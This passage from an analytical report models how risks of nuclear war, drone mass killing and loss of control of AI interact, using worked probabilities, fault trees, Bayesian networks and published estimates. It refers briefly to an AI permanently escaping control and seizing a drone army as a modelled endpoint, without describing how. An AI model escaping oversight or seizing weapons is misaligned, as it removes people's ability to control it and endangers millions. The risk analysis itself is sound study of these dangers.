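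Learning that one catastrophe had happened would also change the estimate for another. In this model, if a nuclear war broke out, the probability that the decade was a hostile one would rise from 30% to 0.018/0.025 = 72%. The probability of loss of control would then rise from 4.5% to 6.6%, even though the war does nothing in the model to cause it. (A real war would also have direct effects on AI development, which could raise or lower the figure.)

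The common cause matters even more to anyone deciding what to do. Ending hostility would cut the total from 7.23% to 4.16%. A specialist in nuclear war would see only the nuclear pathway fall from 2.5% to 1%, and would miss about half of the total reduction. In this example, ending hostility would even achieve more than making nuclear war impossible, which would leave a total of 4.91%. That comparison ignores cost, which any choice between projects has to include. Founders Pledge's biggest concern about work on great-power competition is that progress is difficult, because states have strong incentives to compete.

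The reduction also depends on hostility being a real cause. Low air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and leads to storms, so tampering with the barometer won't prevent a storm. Angry speeches and cancelled summits may likewise be signs of danger rather than causes of it. If two governments agreed to speak politely while continuing to fear each other and arm, the risk might hardly change.

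One common cause may not account for all of the dependence. Suppose that in a hostile decade advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, nuclear war has a 9% chance and loss of control a 16% chance, and if it doesn't, the chances are 3% and zero. The averages under hostility are still 6% and 8%, as before, but the chance of both disasters is now 0.5 × 9% × 16% = 0.72%, compared with 0.48% when hostility was the only common cause. Dividing the world into "hostile" and "not hostile" also misses some dependence, because some hostile decades are much worse than others, and every catastrophe is more likely in the worst ones. A model with a single two-way split will therefore often give too low a chance of joint disasters.

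### When dependence changes the total

Dependence had little effect on the total in the hostility example because the probabilities were small. The total is the sum of the three probabilities minus the overlaps, and each overlap is a product of small numbers. Raising an overlap from 0.11% to 0.17% increases it by about half, but hardly affects a total of about 7%.

This reasoning requires the catastrophes to be unlikely even when the common cause is present, not just unlikely on average. Suppose that an all-out war between great powers has a 1% chance of happening in a decade, that such a war would bring a nuclear catastrophe and a mass drone attack with a 90% chance each, and that neither could happen without it. Each catastrophe then has an average probability of 0.9%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1.79%. The true chance is 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99%,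 so assuming independence nearly doubles the total. Assuming independence also underestimates the chance of both by a factor of 100, giving 0.0081% instead of 0.81%.

Probabilities also become large over long periods. For an event with a constant yearly rate λ, Baum and colleagues give the chance of at least one occurrence in t years as

1 − e^(−λt).

A rate of 0.01 a year gives a 9.5% chance over a decade and 63% over a century. 80,000 Hours does a similar calculation for great-power wars, which have happened about twice a century for the past 500 years. That suggests a 2% chance each year and about 80% over 80 years. 80,000 Hours warns that this is too simple, because the risk changes over time and one year's risk is not independent of the next.

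We can also extend the hostility example to a century. Suppose that hostility lasts for the whole century with probability 0.3, and otherwise there is none. Each decade has the same probabilities as before, and no catastrophe prevents another.

| | One decade | One century |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible total | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Total with hostility as common cause | 7.23% | 47.9% |
| Total as if independent | 7.30% | 50.8% |
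| Largest possible total | 7.44% | 60.1% |
| Nuclear war and loss of control, as if independent | 0.11% | 7.3% |
| Nuclear war and loss of control, with common cause | 0.17% | 9.6% |

Assuming independence now overstates the total by about three percentage points, and nuclear war and loss of control both occur in nearly one century in ten. For a single decade with risks as small as these, adding the three probabilities estimates the total well enough. For a century, or for anyone who thinks one of the catastrophes is likely, the model has to include the shared causes even to get the total right.

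## How one pathway can make another more or less likely

Shared causes make catastrophes cluster even if none of them affects the others. But an event on one pathway can also directly raise or lower the later risk on another. For example, a war might lead a government to rush its AI programme. Such a link has a direction, in this case from the war to the AI programme.

If A is an event on one pathway and B is a catastrophe on another, the link changes the probability of B by

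P(A) × [P(B if A happens) − P(B if A does not happen)].

The comparison should be between worlds that were alike until A happened in one and not the other, which leaves out the effect of shared causes. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of losing control of AI from 4% to 8%, the link adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of losing control. An event with a 1% chance can't add more than one point, however large its effect.

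### War and the race for advanced AI

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), a forum post that grew out of work for Founders Pledge, argues that leaders who expect a war are more willing to make large, risky investments in military technology. Spending on military AI has had plenty of room to grow. By one estimate, it took about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020, whereas Germany and the Soviet Union devoted about 75% of their economies to the Second World War at its height. That war led to the atomic bomb, and the tension that followed led to the submarines and missiles that carry nuclear weapons today.

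War also makes somebody more likely to use a dangerous new weapon. poppinfresh estimates the risk separately for a century with a great-power war and a century without one. If new weapons of great destructive power exist, the chance that someone deploys them is 30–70% with a war and 5–30% without. The chance that deployment then leads to an existential catastrophe is 0.5–25% with a war and 0.1–15% without. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives a risk of 6.4% with a war (50% × 12.75%) and 1.3% without (17.5% × 7.55%), so war increases the risk about fivefold. These estimates are intuitions about all new weapons, not only AI, and poppinfresh expects more research to change some of them tenfold.

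The model omits tension that stops short of war, because poppinfresh was too unsure of its effects. Several academics disliked the model because it ran once from war to weapons to disaster, with no feedback loops. A new weapon can increase tension between two countries, and the tension can then lead to more weapons.

War could also slow AI development. Fighting around Taiwan could cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a government that is losing ground may move its engineers from long-term research to drones. A long standoff seems more likely to speed up the AI race than a war that destroys chip factories.

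### How fear of a rival's AI could lead to nuclear war

A government that expects a rival to build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone has a motive to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is especially plausible if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. It is hard to see how any country could, since it could break the promise once its AI was powerful enough.

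Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a system of deterrence based on this motive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically attack the data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to race, so deterrence would postpone superintelligence.

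The proposal has nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s American officials considered plans to attack China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. These cases are good evidence that preventive attacks are tempting, and some evidence that governments can resist the temptation.

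MAIM therefore links the AI and nuclear pathways in two opposite ways. It could reduce the danger from AI by slowing the race, which would allow more time for safety research and laws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but expect the delay to be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers could train advanced systems without the huge data centres that make good targets.

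If AI companies become very good at keeping out spies and hackers, a government that wants to stop them would have only missiles left, and using them could start a nuclear war. Cyberattacks may already be a weaker option than they seem, since few have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between states that are good at them. The government might also fire at the wrong building because it was wrong about where its rival was training its most advanced model. The rival may have caused that mistake by hiding its work.

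Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke the other to attack. Nuclear weapons are a fairly fixed threat, but AI systems improve from month to month, so a threshold that both sides understood last year may mean little now. An official on one side may also never have heard of it.

The same security measures can therefore reduce one risk and raise another. Protecting a data centre makes it harder for a rival to steal the model, which helps a careful developer keep its lead, but it may also leave the rival with no option short of a military attack. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that both remained vulnerable. An equivalent treaty for AI would limit how far a country could shield its data centres. A government might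 refuse to sign, especially if it also worried about theft of its models.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the prediction that capable states would threaten sabotage and argues for measures to stabilise the situation. If the prediction is right, the realistic alternative to managed deterrence is unmanaged sabotage, which sounds worse. But an AI race raises the risk of nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether racing or deterrence raises it more.

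Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off. If sabotage cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8% to 5%, it would lower the total risk of catastrophe only if it raised the risk of nuclear war by less than about three percentage points. Someone who considers permanent loss of control much worse than nuclear war would accept a larger increase.

A massacre by drones that falls well short of a global catastrophe could also cause one by leading to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that swarms could do great harm without clearly crossing a line that would justify a nuclear response. The victim might put up with several attacks and then threaten to use force to stop them. Swarms could also quickly attack nuclear weapons or the command system directly.

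### Facing a second disaster

People who survive one disaster may be less able to deal with the next. A nuclear war could destroy the governments and laboratories that test AI systems and leave the survivors so desperate for labour and medicine that they deploy whatever AI they can build.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubted that such "double catastrophes" add much to the total risk. If two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Even if the first made the second ten times as likely, the link would add only 0.01 × (10% − 1%) = 0.09 percentage points to the chance of both. Ord said that few people had tried to put together frightening cases and that he was open to them.

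poppinfresh arrives at a similarly low figure. Given a great-power war, the chance that the weakened survivors then suffer an existential catastrophe is put at around 1 in 10,000. One reason is a calculation by Luisa Rodriguez about a disaster that kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000 alive. If they live in 80 separate groups and each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600.

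That result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would affect all 80 groups at once, so if one group's crops failed, the others' probably would too. The chance that everyone dies could then be far higher than 1 in 4,600, though still much lower than 90% if some groups lived near the sea or had large stores of food.

The calculation is also limited to extinction, whereas people can lose control of AI while billions of them are still alive. Weakening a society matters most when the next danger it faces is already large. In the interview, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%, combining a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. If a limited war damaged institutions enough to raise that 10% by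 a tenth, it would add one percentage point of risk given that the war happened, which is 100 times the figure from poppinfresh.

### Links that lower the risk

A nuclear war could delay advanced AI by destroying data centres, chip factories and the power stations that supply them. A model that leaves this out will wrongly include AI disasters in scenarios where no data centres are working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI could cause a catastrophe at many stages, including long after someone first builds advanced AI, so the delay may not reduce the risk in the long run. Survivors who rebuilt the industry would face the same problem, probably with fewer resources.

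A frightening crisis can lead rivals to reduce the risk of a later one, even if nobody dies. During the Cuban missile crisis, communication between Kennedy and Khrushchev was difficult and dangerously slow, and afterwards they set up a direct line between their governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Cold War as proof that serious rivals can cooperate on a large scale. A near miss caused by military AI might have a similar effect. In the formula, A would then be the near miss, and it would lower the probability of B.

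It is risky to count on a crisis making leaders more cautious, because they can learn only from crises they hear about. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm of 1983 secret, so the incident did nothing at the time to improve early-warning rules. A government can also respond to a scare by buying faster weapons.

Progress on one problem can make another worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that if a takeover by misaligned AI turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more likely, since an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a dictator. Rival governments might also fear such an AI more, so a breakthrough in alignment could lower the risk of losing control while giving other countries a stronger motive for sabotage.

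Hostility may even offer some protection. poppinfresh suggests that a divided world is less likely to adopt the same bad policy everywhere, and gives the example of Covid-19, which would have been worse if every country had copied those that handled it badly. Similarly, two armed forces that refuse to share software are less likely to suffer the same fault at the same time.

### An example with numbers

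The following invented example combines several links. Whether great powers go to war during some period affects the chance of nuclear war and, if there is no nuclear war, the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI.

| | Without military AI | With military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 10% | 12% |
| Nuclear war, if there is a great-power war | 10% | 13% |
| Nuclear war, if there is not | 0.5% | 0.5% |
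| AI catastrophe, in a war that stays non-nuclear | 8% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe, with no war of either kind | 4% | 4.5% |
| At least one catastrophe | 5.75% | 6.98% |

Without military AI, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 17.2% if there is a great-power war, and 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.04 = 4.48% if there is not. The overall chance is 0.1 × 17.2% + 0.9 × 4.48% = 5.75%. With military AI, the same steps using the second column give 21.7% if there is a war and 4.98% if there is not, for an overall chance of 6.98%.

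Military AI therefore adds 1.23 percentage points. Raising only the chance of great-power war adds 0.25 points, raising only the chance that such a war turns nuclear adds 0.28, and raising only the two AI figures adds 0.63, for a total of 1.16. The other 0.07 points, about 6% of the increase, come from compounding and appear only when the changes happen together.

Studying each change separately and adding up the results would give nearly the right total. This is partly because the changes are modest, at between an eighth and a third of the original values. It is also because more than a third of the increase comes from AI catastrophes in peacetime, which don't depend on how often wars happen or turn nuclear.

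The example also contains a small effect in the other direction. The higher chance of nuclear use raises the probability of nuclear war by 0.1 × 3% = 0.30 percentage points but raises the total risk by only 0.28, because some of those cases would otherwise have had an AI catastrophe.

### When compounding would dominate

Compounding becomes important when the changes are large. Suppose that military AI multiplies the chance of war, the chance of nuclear use in war and the chance of an AI catastrophe in war by the same number, but does not change the peacetime figures.

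| Wartime figures multiplied by | New total | Increase, in points | Sum of separate increases | Share due to compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.4% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 10% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 4.39 | 2.91 | 34% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 11.42 | 5.82 | 49% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 20.62 | 8.74 | 58% |

Compounding accounts for more than half of the increase only if military AI more than triples all three figures. Anyone who says that the interactions are the main danger should be prepared to defend a similarly strong claim.

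The threshold is lower when a catastrophe needs two rare things at once. Suppose a disaster requires both a misaligned AI and an army automated enough for it to seize, and each has an independent 1% chance. The risk of disaster is then 0.01%. Raising either chance alone to 10% adds 0.09 percentage points, but raising both brings the risk to 1%. About 82% of that increase comes from compounding, which separate studies of armies and AI models would miss.

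The sabotage link may also be strong enough for compounding to dominate. In ordinary years, a nuclear power has almost no reason to fire missiles at another's territory. If it believed its rival was weeks away from permanent dominance, its chance of starting a war might rise much more than threefold, and the chance of that war turning nuclear might rise too. Of the links discussed here, this one is the most likely to make compounding dominate, though that judgment depends on how leaders would react to a situation that has never occurred.

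### Measuring a risk factor

Ord uses a thought experiment to measure the importance of a risk factor. Imagine a button that rules out any war between great powers for the next century. The importance of great-power war is the amount by which pressing the button would lower total existential risk. For a factor F and an existential catastrophe X,

contribution of F = P(X as things stand) − P(X if F were removed).

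Some factors, such as international tension, vary by degree. For a factor F with level f, the slope dP(X)/df is the rate at which the probability of existential catastrophe, P(X), changes as f increases. If the slope is negative, increasing f makes catastrophe less likely, and the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls F a security factor.

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of the total risk. He put the total for the century at 1 in 6, so great-power war would contribute about 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He put the risk from asteroids far below 1%. Donors can use this measure to compare work on peace directly with work on asteroids, even though a war might never kill everyone by itself.

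The formula works for any catastrophe, including the one in the invented example. Without military AI, ruling out great-power war would cut the total from 5.75% to 4.48%, so war contributes about 1.3 percentage points. With military AI, war contributes 2.0 points, and each percentage point of war risk adds 0.17 points to the total instead of 0.13. In this example, military AI therefore makes war more likely and preventing it more valuable.

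Ord also warned that contributions need not add up, because factors overlap. In the example, removing military AI would lower the risk by 1.2 points and ruling out great-power war would lower it by 2.0, but doing both would lower it by 2.5 rather than 3.2. Some of the risk that would be avoided by removing military AI would already be gone if great-power war were ruled out.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems that already exist, or that developers have a clear path to building, can raise existential risk without becoming generally intelligent. In one chain of events it describes, the belief that a rival country is pulling ahead in AI can be enough to create a competition, even if the belief is wrong. The competition then discourages safety precautions, pushes governments to invest in autonomous weapons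 and makes it harder to cooperate on anything else. It may end in an "AI cold war" with a higher chance of real fighting.

They aimed to show that such chains exist. They deliberately said little about the benefits of AI and did not assess its net effect, which Ord's formula requires. Near-term AI could be a risk factor through competition and a security factor through better early warning, and their argument can't show which effect is larger.

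Deogin rejects the distinction between direct and indirect risks. If a nuclear war kills nearly everyone and the last survivor trips on a rock and falls off a cliff, it would be odd to call the rock the direct cause of extinction. In a more realistic case, a pandemic spreads through world trade and countries cut transport links, which causes famine because climate change has already damaged harvests. Neither the pandemic nor climate change would have caused a collapse alone. This is a fair objection to classifying risks as direct or indirect, but it does not undermine Ord's measure, which is based only on what would happen without the factor.

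### Disruptions that build up

The three pathways each end in one large event, such as a nuclear exchange. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive, meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. The alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock that it would once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

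Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made people distrust almost everything they read, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs, and household devices are full of security holes. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot as one system after another fails. Distrust from the fake media deepens social divisions and makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which desperate states may use AI weapons with no legal limits. Military AI appears only near the end of the story, after civilian failures have removed most of what might have restrained its use.

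Risk can build up when society doesn't fully recover between disruptions. As an invented example, suppose that ten disruptions hit the world in turn and that the first has a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse. If society recovers fully each time, the chance of a collapse across all ten is about 1%. If society only partly recovers from the same disruptions, so that each one raises the chance for the next by half, the tenth has a 3.8% chance of causing a collapse and the overall risk is about 11%.

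One objection to this theory is that nobody could ever test it, because too many small effects interact over too many years to track, and a theory that fits any event predicts nothing. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, so a simpler theory would only hide it. Researchers could monitor how far stresses have built up, look for early signs that a system is close to a threshold, and use computer simulations to study how failures spread.

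The reply succeeds for parts of the theory. Researchers can measure whether a power grid recovers more slowly from a second attack than from a first, or whether a government that has just faced one crisis reacts more rashly to the next alarm. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Evidence that a grid recovers slowly from a blackout, for example, does not show that civilisation would end. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that models of these feedbacks still need checking against historical data and controlled experiments.

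History offers a partial test of the theory, and the results are mostly reassuring. poppinfresh notes that the two world wars are not visible on a graph of world population. In response to a similar point about past collapses, Kasirzadeh says that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. That may be right, but the theory also allows for temporary recoveries within a long decline, so it is compatible with almost any recovery. To make it testable, its supporters would have to name in advance the quantities they expect to get worse, such as the time countries need to restore power or agree on a ceasefire, and accept steady improvement as evidence against the theory.

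Deogin would rather explore a range of possible futures than forecast one, and concedes that thinking in terms of complex systems makes it hard to set priorities. A model of separate pathways can represent part of the accumulative view by having each limited disaster raise the probabilities of later events, but it can't include disruptions that nobody has thought of.

### If advanced AI arrives within a few years

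The risks of nuclear war and loss of control could fall in the same few years, although people often call the first near-term and the second long-term. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, use "long-term AI" to mean systems with at least human-level general intelligence. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, such systems could arrive before 2028.

Nuclear war would then have less time to come first. At an invented rate of 0.5% a year, it has a 14% chance of happening before an advanced AI that is 30 years away, but only a 1.5% chance before one that is three years away. Its effect in delaying AI would therefore matter much less. However, fear of a rival's AI might raise the yearly rate. If the rate rose to 2%, the chance over three years would be almost 6%.

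Today's leaders would also feel that fear, and they would be relying on today's warning systems and nuclear arsenals. A plan to replace vulnerable missiles in the 2040s would not stop a sabotage campaign from escalating in 2028. On a short timeline, the same small group of officials would have to handle the nuclear danger and advanced AI at once. With more time, it would make sense to reduce the nuclear danger first.

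The links that lower risk would probably weaken most, because they are slow. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow took about eight months to agree on a hotline and almost ten years to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A crisis over AI in 2027 might frighten governments just as much, but they could have very little time to negotiate before the next one. Gradual accumulation would also have less time to do damage, which makes Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario less relevant to the first arrival of advanced AI and more relevant to the years that follow.

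## Building a risk model with several pathways

Each calculation so far has covered one piece of the problem, such as a chain of steps, a shared cause or a link. A full model has to include all of these pieces and make its author's assumptions clear to other people. Risk analysts mostly use three kinds of diagram for this.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate uses the earlier formula for the chance that at least one happens.

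A leader who orders a nuclear launch in error must first believe that an attack has begun AND decide to respond before the warheads land. The belief could come from a faulty satellite OR a faked video OR a wrong summary by a chatbot. The NASA guide *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) tells analysts to look only for the immediate cause at each step. An analyst who went straight from the launch to the satellite would miss the faked video and the chatbot's summary.

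A fault tree is good at showing where one safeguard would block several routes. But it covers only the disaster at the top, and only the causes that its author considers realistic. Each event in the tree either happens or doesn't, so a tree for "nuclear war" doesn't distinguish one warhead from a thousand. Adding detail doesn't always help. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees that went too deep than trees that stopped too soon. For example, a valve can have over a hundred parts, and hardly anyone has failure data for them.

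An event tree runs forward from a starting event and branches wherever the next step could go more than one way. After a false alarm, the first branch might be whether a second sensor contradicts it. If the sensor doesn't, the next is whether the officers on duty reject the alarm, and if they don't, whether the leader waits. The tree preserves the order of events and shows near misses as well as disasters, but it is worse at showing what the branches have in common. If the officers and the leader rely on the same software, an analyst who estimates separately how often each of them catches an error will overstate the protection.

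A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each variable has a probability for every state of the variables pointing to it. Hostility between great powers can appear once, with arrows to everything it affects. New evidence, such as news of an armed clash, updates every connected probability at once.

The drawback of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities somebody has to supply. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 of them, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes this growth and also that the arrows can't form a loop. To represent feedback, modellers commonly copy the network for each period, so that this year's tension leads to more weapons, which raise next year's tension.

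### What reactors taught engineers about independence

Jackson and colleagues identify the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

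Reactors depend on backups, such as a second pump that takes over if the first fails. An AND gate makes the pair look very safe, but if both pumps draw from the same tank, an empty tank stops them both. In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged the wiring of several safety systems at once, including backup cooling for one of the reactors.

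The beta factor is the simplest way to include such common-cause failures in a model. Let Q be the probability that one component fails when needed, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause which disables all the components together. For n identical components,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

Suppose a backup generator fails on 1% of attempts. If failures are independent, two generators both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and three all fail once in a million. If 10% of failures come from a cause that disables every generator, two fail together about once in 930 attempts, and three about once in 1,000. The third generator then reduces the chance of total failure by only about 7%, rather than by a factor of 100.

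The same calculation applies to missile warning. Suppose that a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both, and that 5% of each system's false alarms come from a fault in that model. Both systems then give a false alarm on about one day in 20,000, and adding a third sensor that feeds the same model would barely reduce that rate. Reactor engineers can estimate this share, β, from failure records. Nobody outside the armed forces has comparable records for AI in early warning, so modellers should try several values and never set β to zero without saying so.

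### Hellman's four steps

The best-developed models of any of the three pathways concern nuclear war. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated how often a crisis like the one over Cuba would end in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues set out the calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

- 0.06 events a year that could start such a crisis
- a 0.33 chance that an event becomes a crisis
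- a 0.1 to 0.5 chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- a 0.1 to 0.5 chance that this leads to full-scale war

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or a chance of between 2% and 39% over a century, using the formula 1 − e^(−λt).

Baum and colleagues think Hellman should also have used ranges for the first two numbers, because they rest on only three events in about 50 years: the Cuban crisis itself, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Part of this uncertainty cancels out when the two numbers are multiplied. If Hellman had counted five events instead of three, the first number would have risen to 0.1 and the second would have fallen to 0.2, but their product would still be 0.02. The estimate is still fragile because it depends on the number of real crises. There was only one, so one more would have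 doubled the estimate and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

The model also leaves out false alarms in calm times. Hellman thought the chance of deterrence failing from any cause was about 1% per year, so by that estimate this chain covers at most half of the risk.

### False alarms in calm and in crisis

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree to model a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. The tree works with rates, meaning the average number of events per year. Rates are convenient because the rates of different kinds of event simply add up, and because multiplying a rate by the chance that an event goes further gives the rate of the further event:

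total rate = sum over all kinds of event of (rate of event × probability of each later step).

The model follows the American procedure for handling launch warnings. When one sensor indicates a launch, officers hold a conference to examine it. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor also indicates a launch, they hold a more serious conference. They held either two of these a year or none. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch.

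In calm times, the model requires both kinds of sensor to agree. In a crisis, a warning from a single sensor is enough if nobody can explain it in time. If warnings take y minutes on average to resolve and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that a warning is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With an invented average of three minutes, that chance is 0.7% if the leader has 15 minutes and 14% if the leader has six.

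Barrett and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 sets of inputs from ranges they considered credible and calculated the yearly probability of a mistaken launch for each set.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises therefore account for about half of the risk in the main version. Yet Barrett and colleagues assumed that a crisis begins in 0% to 6% of years and lasts 13 to 30 days, so on average the two countries spend about 0.16% of the time in one. In this model, a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, a difference that a single average rate for all days would not show.

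The most useful results are comparisons. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. It would fall to 0.5% if only one country did so, or if both countries lowered their alert level half of the time. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than the exact values.

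Cutting the number of false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because the model estimates the chance of an alarm escalating from the number of past alarms that did not. After 32 harmless alarms, the formula gives an average chance of 1 in 34 that the next one will escalate, but after 16 it gives 1 in 18. Fewer alarms provide less evidence of safety, which raises the estimated risk per alarm even if the true risk has not changed. A defence ministry that took the result literally would undervalue better sensors.

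### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

Baum and colleagues later widened the fault tree to cover all nuclear-armed states. Six of their 14 scenarios are deliberate first strikes. These begin with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, each of which may escalate intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state fires because it wrongly thinks it is under nuclear attack. Four of these begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a weather rocket, a human error or a technical fault.

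Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought any numbers would be mostly guesswork. Their list of scenarios is still a good check on a model of military AI. Fear that AI has located a country's submarines fits under a crisis that escalates, and a misreading by warning software fits under technical faults. A faked video planted by a third party has no obvious place, since it is neither an honest mistake nor a real event that looks like an attack. They designed the model so that others could add scenarios, and deliberate deception should be the first addition.

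The 14 scenarios also overlap in practice. Baum and colleagues count the Cuban missile crisis under several of them because it came close to each. That works for a catalogue of dangers, but a model that adds up probabilities needs a rule for assigning each war to one scenario.

### Current models of AI risk

Barrett and Baum also drew a fault tree for advanced AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). It deals with an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. The tree includes features of the AI and of how people develop and manage it. A second kind of diagram adds decisions that could reduce the risk. They intended the model as a foundation for later estimates.

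*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps six risks as separate flowcharts without numbers. In one, an AI race increases tension until some minor event sets off a war. According to the paper, the risks would interact in reality. For example, an AI race might produce an authoritarian government that then hacks another country's autonomous weapons.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed recent quantitative method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and test it on cyberattacks. To estimate yearly risk, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They estimate each factor with and without AI, and the difference between the two results is the risk that AI adds. Small trees describe the steps of an attack,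 and a Bayesian network joins the trees. Each shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, can be a single variable with arrows to every step it affects.

This method suits the drone pathway, which has attackers who make attempts. It fits inadvertent nuclear war less well, because nobody is trying to cause the disaster. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They also admit to some shortcuts, such as treating the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although more people will try something that works. On the drone pathway this would be a serious omission, because a government that expects its drones to get through has much more reason to launch them.

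Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. They point out in particular that modellers often assume inputs are independent and can rarely justify doing so. Part of the reason is the work needed to check every pair of inputs that might be related, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Most models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several different models of the same risk and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk and still both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, which is often what a decision-maker needs to know.

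### Endpoints and starting events

The following model covers the three military pathways over ten years. All its numbers are invented, and they are kept simple so that readers can replace them.

A risk model with several pathways must avoid counting the same disaster twice. A nuclear war might include mass killing by drones, and an AI that had escaped control might start a nuclear war. Sienicki and Sienicki deal with overlapping outcomes by dividing the total probability into branches that can't happen together, even if their causes interact. The simplest way to do that here is to count only the first global catastrophe. Suppose a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least ten million people or permanently ends human control of AI. If drones kill a million people during a nuclear war that kills a hundred million, the catastrophe is nuclear war. If an AI permanently escapes control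 and then seizes a drone army, the catastrophe is loss of control, because that happened first. The probabilities of drone killing, nuclear war and loss of control then add up exactly to the total. This method ignores any later catastrophe, so someone planning for recovery would need to continue the model past the first one.

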